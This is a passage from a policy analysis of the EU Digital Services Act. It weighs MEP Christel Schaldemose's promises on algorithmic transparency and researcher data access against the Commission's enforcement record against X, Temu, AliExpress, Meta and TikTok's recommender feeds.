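After the committee vote in December 2021, Schaldemose said in EU Reporter that "we are opening up the black box of algorithms". The next month she told Rogal that this would happen "in real time and all the time, whenever the algorithm is changed".

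Recommender systems keep learning from new data, and platforms constantly test and adjust them, but the DSA requires a new assessment only once a year and before platforms launch a feature likely to have a critical impact. Parliament's position of January 2022 called for one before platforms launched new services, which would not have covered every change to an algorithm either.

The platform first decides for itself whether a new feature is critical. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules for this decision, but did not say that any particular launch should have triggered an assessment. However, Albert cites TikTok Lite Rewards, which TikTok withdrew from the EU, as an example of what can happen when a company overlooks the assessment.

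The public learns of changes much later. The audits that Solarova and colleagues studied covered August 2023 to June 2024. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), 19 services published their first risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024. If a platform had changed its ranking in September 2023, outsiders would have waited about 14 months for a report on that period, and the report might not have mentioned the change.

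A platform has up to three months after receiving its audit report to publish the documents. It may remove confidential information from the public version, along with details that could endanger security or harm users. The Commission and the coordinator receive the full reports and the reasons for any redactions. They see the reports before the public does, but the reports still cover what a platform did months earlier.

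### Trade secrets and the researchers' queue

Rogal also asked Schaldemose whether platforms would invoke trade secrets to avoid scrutiny of their algorithms. She was "very confident" that this would not undermine the law, because companies would have to open up to the Commission, vetted researchers and NGOs, not to their competitors. They would have to show the parameters of their recommender systems and make sure that the algorithms did not harm society, she said, "but they don't have to reveal their algorithms".

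A researcher can study what a feed recommends to teenagers without seeing its code, which is a good answer to the fear that a rival might copy the algorithm. But Schaldemose went too far in saying that there should be "no discussion about trade secrets". Her own draft kept a recital requiring data access to protect trade secrets. Under Article 40, a platform that receives a researcher's request has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it if access would seriously endanger confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The platform must suggest an alternative and the coordinator decides, so the platform can delay access but cannot veto it.

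Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public platform data through an EU portal. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study systemic risk. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment. The Irish coordinator makes the final decision for platforms based in Ireland. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies how to provide the data.

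The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them concerning social media, and were still assessing them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that none had yet been approved. The coordinators examine applications closely and often question researchers over several rounds. Some care is reasonable with sensitive data, but after more than ten months the system had produced no approvals. Since a platform can raise trade secrets only once a coordinator has sent it a request, Schaldemose's confidence on that point remains untested.

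Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. The European Commission's rules do not require the catalogues to be complete, and although they let researchers request data that a catalogue omits, researchers must first guess that the data exists.

Even the meaning of "data" is open to dispute. Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor its data-access rules define the word, and that platforms tend to interpret it as predefined, aggregated datasets. Such datasets could show how many teenagers saw diet videos, but not how the feed led any one of them to those videos.

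### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 69, the Commission can inspect a company's premises, copy records and require explanations of its algorithms and IT systems. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms without an inspection, and bring in outside experts to help. It also has its own specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.

Schaldemose's remark that platforms need not reveal their algorithms is therefore true of competitors and the public, but not of the Commission. When negotiators reached their deal in April 2022, an announcement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2022) listed "Access to platforms' algorithms now possible" among its main points.

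These powers cover much of what Article 33a would have allowed, but the Commission may choose not to use them, whereas the draft said it "shall" assess the algorithms it received information about. Access to code has limits, because the same ranking formula can produce different feeds as users and posts change. The Commission would also need data on what people saw, and staff who could analyse it.

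In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and ordered it to preserve records of changes to the algorithm until the end of the year. These measures come closer to what Schaldemose had promised than any annual report does, but they applied to one company that was already under investigation.

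## Does she think the duties have worked, and does the record agree?

Between 2023 and early 2025, Schaldemose repeatedly criticised the Commission's enforcement of the DSA but still defended the law's method, which leaves platforms to assess and reduce their own risks. In May 2025 she began asking for fixed rules to protect children, which are harder to reconcile with that method. More staff and quicker decisions would fix poor enforcement, but not a method that does not work.

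### From confidence to impatience

In January 2022, before the law was final, Schaldemose spoke as if the law's wording would be enough to ensure compliance. She told Rogal that the rules would open up the algorithms in real time and that trade secrets would not prevent this.

On 18 October 2023, less than two months after the strictest duties began to apply, Schaldemose called for tough enforcement. Parliament was debating disinformation and illegal content online, days after the Hamas attacks on Israel. She said platforms had to assume their responsibilities or face sanctions, and the Commission had to enforce the law "without further delay", according to Agence Europe's *Christel Schaldemose calls on Commission to stand firm with major digital platforms*. It was early to speak of delay, but Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, said in the same debate that he was not entirely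 satisfied with what the platforms had done during the recent Slovak elections.

By January 2025 Schaldemose had better grounds for criticising the Commission, which had opened investigations into X, TikTok, Meta and Temu but had not fined anyone. She asked it to "tackle things faster", according to heise's *Zuckerberg and Musk*. After a debate in Strasbourg on 21 January she told reporters that the Commission had been "too slow" to act against platforms, including X, and had not prepared enough resources to supervise them. The Journal's *European Commission criticised over lack of action taken against Elon Musk's X* also reports that she acknowledged the new Commission had taken office only on 1 December. This was generous of her, since the previous Commission had already had more than a year to enforce the rules.

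Five weeks later, in Washington, she sounded much more content and gave no sign that she thought enforcement was too slow. She said at CSIS that the Commission was looking into X and "making sure that the rules are enforced". Meta had just announced that it would drop fact-checking in the United States, and she wanted to see how well its replacement worked before calling the change a huge problem. The setting partly explains her change in tone. The White House had threatened tariffs against countries that fine American companies, and she had come to argue against them.

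She also called big fines "our best tool" and said the EU had copied the idea from the United States. In the same answer she conceded that huge fines under the GDPR had "not had that impact". She described banning a platform as a theoretical last resort that would need a court's approval, so the law as she describes it has little else to deter platforms if fines do not.

### Fixed rules for children

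In her draft report of 15 May 2025 on protecting minors online, Schaldemose asks the Commission to propose new legislation. According to Stieffatre's *Christel Schaldemose wants to see a stricter ‘Digital Fairness Act’*, the targets include addictive design, misleading interfaces, advertising aimed at minors and "loot boxes", the random prizes that players buy in video games. Schaldemose wanted a common European system of age verification and a legal duty to build safety into every platform. In the report, she also called for a minimum age of 16 on social media and an end to engagement-based recommendations for minors.

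On 13 July 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the EU should have a minimum age for social media, and Schaldemose gave her full support. In B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), Schaldemose recalls that people rolled their eyes at the idea a few years ago, and says that experts now consider it necessary. The experts who had just reported to von der Leyen recommended a minimum age of 13, with gradual access to suitable services from then until 18, so they support Schaldemose on the principle but not on setting the limit at 16. She also cited Danish figures showing that an average girl in the ninth grade spends over three hours a day on social media, but these figures do not measure how much harm that time does.

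Her proposal to end engagement-based recommendations departs from her position in 2022, when she told Rogal she preferred checking an algorithm's effects to listing what it may not do. The DSA lets a platform argue that a feed ranked by engagement is safe enough for 14-year-olds once it has added safeguards, and her proposal would rule out that argument. For adults, risk assessment would continue, and her proposal would add to it. The approach resembles her 2021 draft of the DSA, which would have switched profiling off by default for everyone.

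Her old objection to prescriptive rules, that engineers move faster than legislators, applies to some of the new proposals more than others. Companies can replace a forbidden feature, such as a loot box, with a similar one under another name. A rule against ranking by engagement should last longer because it concerns the system's purpose, but a regulator would need to look inside the system to enforce it.

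An age limit would reduce the number of children exposed, which may be reason enough to have one, but it would not change the algorithm or make platforms accountable for their feeds. A girl who joined Instagram on her sixteenth birthday could still follow the path from recipes to anorexia that Schaldemose has described since 2022. Von der Leyen also acknowledged that children can get around age restrictions.

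### What the Commission has punished

In a DSA case against a very large platform, the Commission opens proceedings and, if it suspects a breach, sends the company preliminary findings. The company can inspect the file and reply, and the Commission consults a board of the national coordinators. The Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine only after these steps.

| Company | Subject | Latest known stage |
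|---|---|---|
| X | Blue checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' data access | Non-compliance decision and €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 |
| X | Recommender system | Investigation, with no decision when the Commission imposed the fine |
| Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | Non-compliance decision and €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | Non-compliance decision and €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 |
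| Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 |
| Meta | Rabbit holes on Instagram | Investigation since May 2024, with no preliminary findings by 6 November 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 |
| TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, 24 July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 |

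The fine on X was the first under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams, and that researchers could not properly examine its advertising archive. X also failed to give researchers the data access the law requires. In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi welcomed the decision as proof that the law can be enforced.

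Alexandra Geese, who negotiated the DSA for the Greens, was less impressed. In *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy*, Geese (2025) argues that the Commission had not touched X's algorithms, which she considers the main instrument of political manipulation. She is right that the decision did not cover them. She also claims that X systematically favours far-right and pro-Putin voices in Europe. Gauthier and colleagues found in their experiment that X's algorithm promoted conservative activists to American users in 2023. This fits part of her claim but does not establish a deliberate policy or the same effect in Europe. Researchers would need X's data to find out, so the data-access part of the decision is more relevant to her concern than she acknowledges. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its advertising archive and data access.

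The Temu decision is more important for Schaldemose's method, because the Commission punished a company for assessing its own risks badly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace. It also had not properly examined how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread illegal goods. Testers acting for the Commission bought products on the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could choke a child.

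Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, sees a wider shift toward judging how companies construct and justify their risk assessments. That scrutiny was missing when auditors checked only whether a platform had a process. But Temu was a comparatively easy case, because a laboratory can show that a charger is dangerous and there is no equivalent test for a sequence of lawful videos.

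*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes the penalty on AliExpress, which also concerned counterfeit and unsafe goods, as the largest under the DSA at the time. None of the three fines required a social media company to change how it ranks posts. Temu comes closest to changing a ranking, since the Commission accepted its corrective plan in October. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu must examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods and has four months to produce an interim assessment.

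The clearest change to any feed so far came from the Dutch case against Meta, not from the Commission. The change concerned users' choice of feed rather than how Meta ranks posts.

### The For You feed

The Commission's latest case against TikTok concerns almost the same harm that Schaldemose cited from Haugen. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes an endless stream in which each interaction brings more of the same, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. A user who keeps watching weight-loss videos may receive more of them, and the Commission warns that this can worsen an existing eating disorder.

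The Commission found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor done enough to reduce it. TikTok tries to vary what people see, but similar videos still appeared too often. Pressing "not interested" might not help either, because the system gave more weight to how long someone watched. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and can still contest them before the Commission decides.

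TikTok had considered the danger in its 2025 risk report. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that the report discusses "Concentrated Content", meaning videos that break no rule but may do harm when someone sees many of them. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but these ratings cover a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use, so a reader cannot tell how serious the company thinks rabbit holes are.

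TikTok also used the wrong kind of evidence to support the lower rating. It cited the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, the system for varying recommendations works on videos that TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals cannot show whether a teenager is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. A useful assessment would have counted how often similar videos followed one another before and after the safeguard was introduced.

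This case partly supports both complaints about the DSA. TikTok was left to assess itself, and it named the right risk and then measured something else, which is a failure of the method. But the same duty gave the Commission a legal basis for objecting, without Parliament having to ban a particular feature first. If the Commission now secures a better feed, Schaldemose's original approach will have worked, though very late. She told Rogal that platforms could not wait three years for the next regulation. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued the For You findings more than two years and eight months later.

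The findings are also in tension with her arm's-length principle. In January 2025, The Journal reported, the Commission was still arguing that it should not tell platforms how best to change their sites. Telling TikTok to disable viewing time as a signal comes close to doing that. Such an instruction may be unavoidable once a company's own measures have failed, because demanding "effective" measures would restart the argument. It would also go further than Schaldemose's proposal for minors by covering adults too. It would still leave likes as a signal. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people sometimes like a video to draw others' attention to the subject, not because they want to see more of it.

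In February the Commission had objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as its personalised recommender system, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). In July it turned to the accounts of minors. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that children can make their accounts public, and that TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user. In this case the recommender system creates a risk for the child who posts, which Schaldemose's anorexia example does not cover.

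### Slow, careful or too powerful?

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now in charge of the DSA, answered her critics in the January 2025 debate. She wanted timely enforcement but also "decisions that stand in court", and planned to raise the number of staff working on the law to 200, according to Kroet in *EU tech chief defends Commission's digital enforcement in face of criticism*. If judges annulled the first decision on a feed, every platform would have a reason to resist the next one. The Temu case, for which the Commission gathered test purchases, customs data and the company's replies to two formal requests, took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine.

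But as Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out, the Commission need not wait for the TikTok case to end, because it can order interim measures during an investigation if users face an urgent risk of serious harm. The Commission has warned in writing of worsening eating disorders, so it could reasonably argue that the risk is urgent. It would still have to choose a measure that a court would accept as proportionate, and an order to redesign the whole feed might not qualify.

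Politics may also have slowed things. Jóźwiak's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* considers the role of geopolitics in the Commission's decisions. Later work also supports Schaldemose's complaint about resources. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) call enforcement of the EU's digital laws fragmented, chronically under-resourced and open to political interference, and think the gap between the laws and actual compliance is widening.

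The pace of enforcement has nevertheless picked up. *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Commission had issued 13 sets of preliminary findings under the DSA and was planning enforcement actions every month. Schaldemose's criticism of the pace as "too slow" was fair in January 2025, but after the summer of 2026 it fits the cases on social media feeds much better than those on marketplaces.

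Fines are less certain to do what she hoped. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, argues that fines alone cannot change business models built on engagement, and notes that Meta takes in $650 million a day. The record fine on AliExpress equals roughly one day of Meta's revenue. A fine near the legal maximum would be far larger, at around €10 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The Commission has not imposed anything close to that, so the theory that Schaldemose took from the United States has not been fully tested. Chapman would add measurable targets and independent monitoring of whether a redesign reduces harm. The difficulty of checking Meta's compliance in the Netherlands supports his case for monitoring.

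Other politicians think the Commission should do less. Nicola Procaccini, who co-leads the conservative ECR group in Parliament, told the January 2025 debate that calls for stricter enforcement were an overreaction to the left's "declining dominance" of political discussion on social media. Some members called the law a means of censorship and wanted users to judge for themselves what is true. The three fines do little to support that charge, since they were for misleading checkmarks, closed archives and poor control of dangerous goods. A decision on political content in X's feed would test it much better, because the Commission would have to show that X's ranking endangers elections without appearing to choose which opinions people see.

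### ChatGPT and the evaluation

Diena.lt's *ES griežtina taisykles, taikomas „ChatGPT“, „Reddit“ ir „Roblox“* reports that the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties in August 2026. A newly designated service has four months to comply, so OpenAI's first DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT is due in December. Nobody drafting the law in 2021 had a chatbot in mind, and a rule about the order of posts in a feed would barely apply to a service that composes a single answer. A general duty to look for systemic risks can still apply. That flexibility is the best recent argument for the approach Schaldemose defended to Rogal, provided that OpenAI's assessment is more thorough than TikTok's was.

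The Commission's view of compliance is mixed. It has accepted corrective plans from X and Temu, and in December 2025 it closed one investigation of TikTok after the company made commitments, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025). Yet Virkkunen said Temu's risk assessment left regulators and the public "in the dark". The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) lists addictive design among the problems the law is meant to address, and the Commission had issued its first findings on TikTok's design only eleven days before publishing it.

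On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence, where platforms, researchers and campaigners can say whether the law needs firmer enforcement or different rules. The cases on TikTok's and Instagram's rabbit holes will still be open when they respond.
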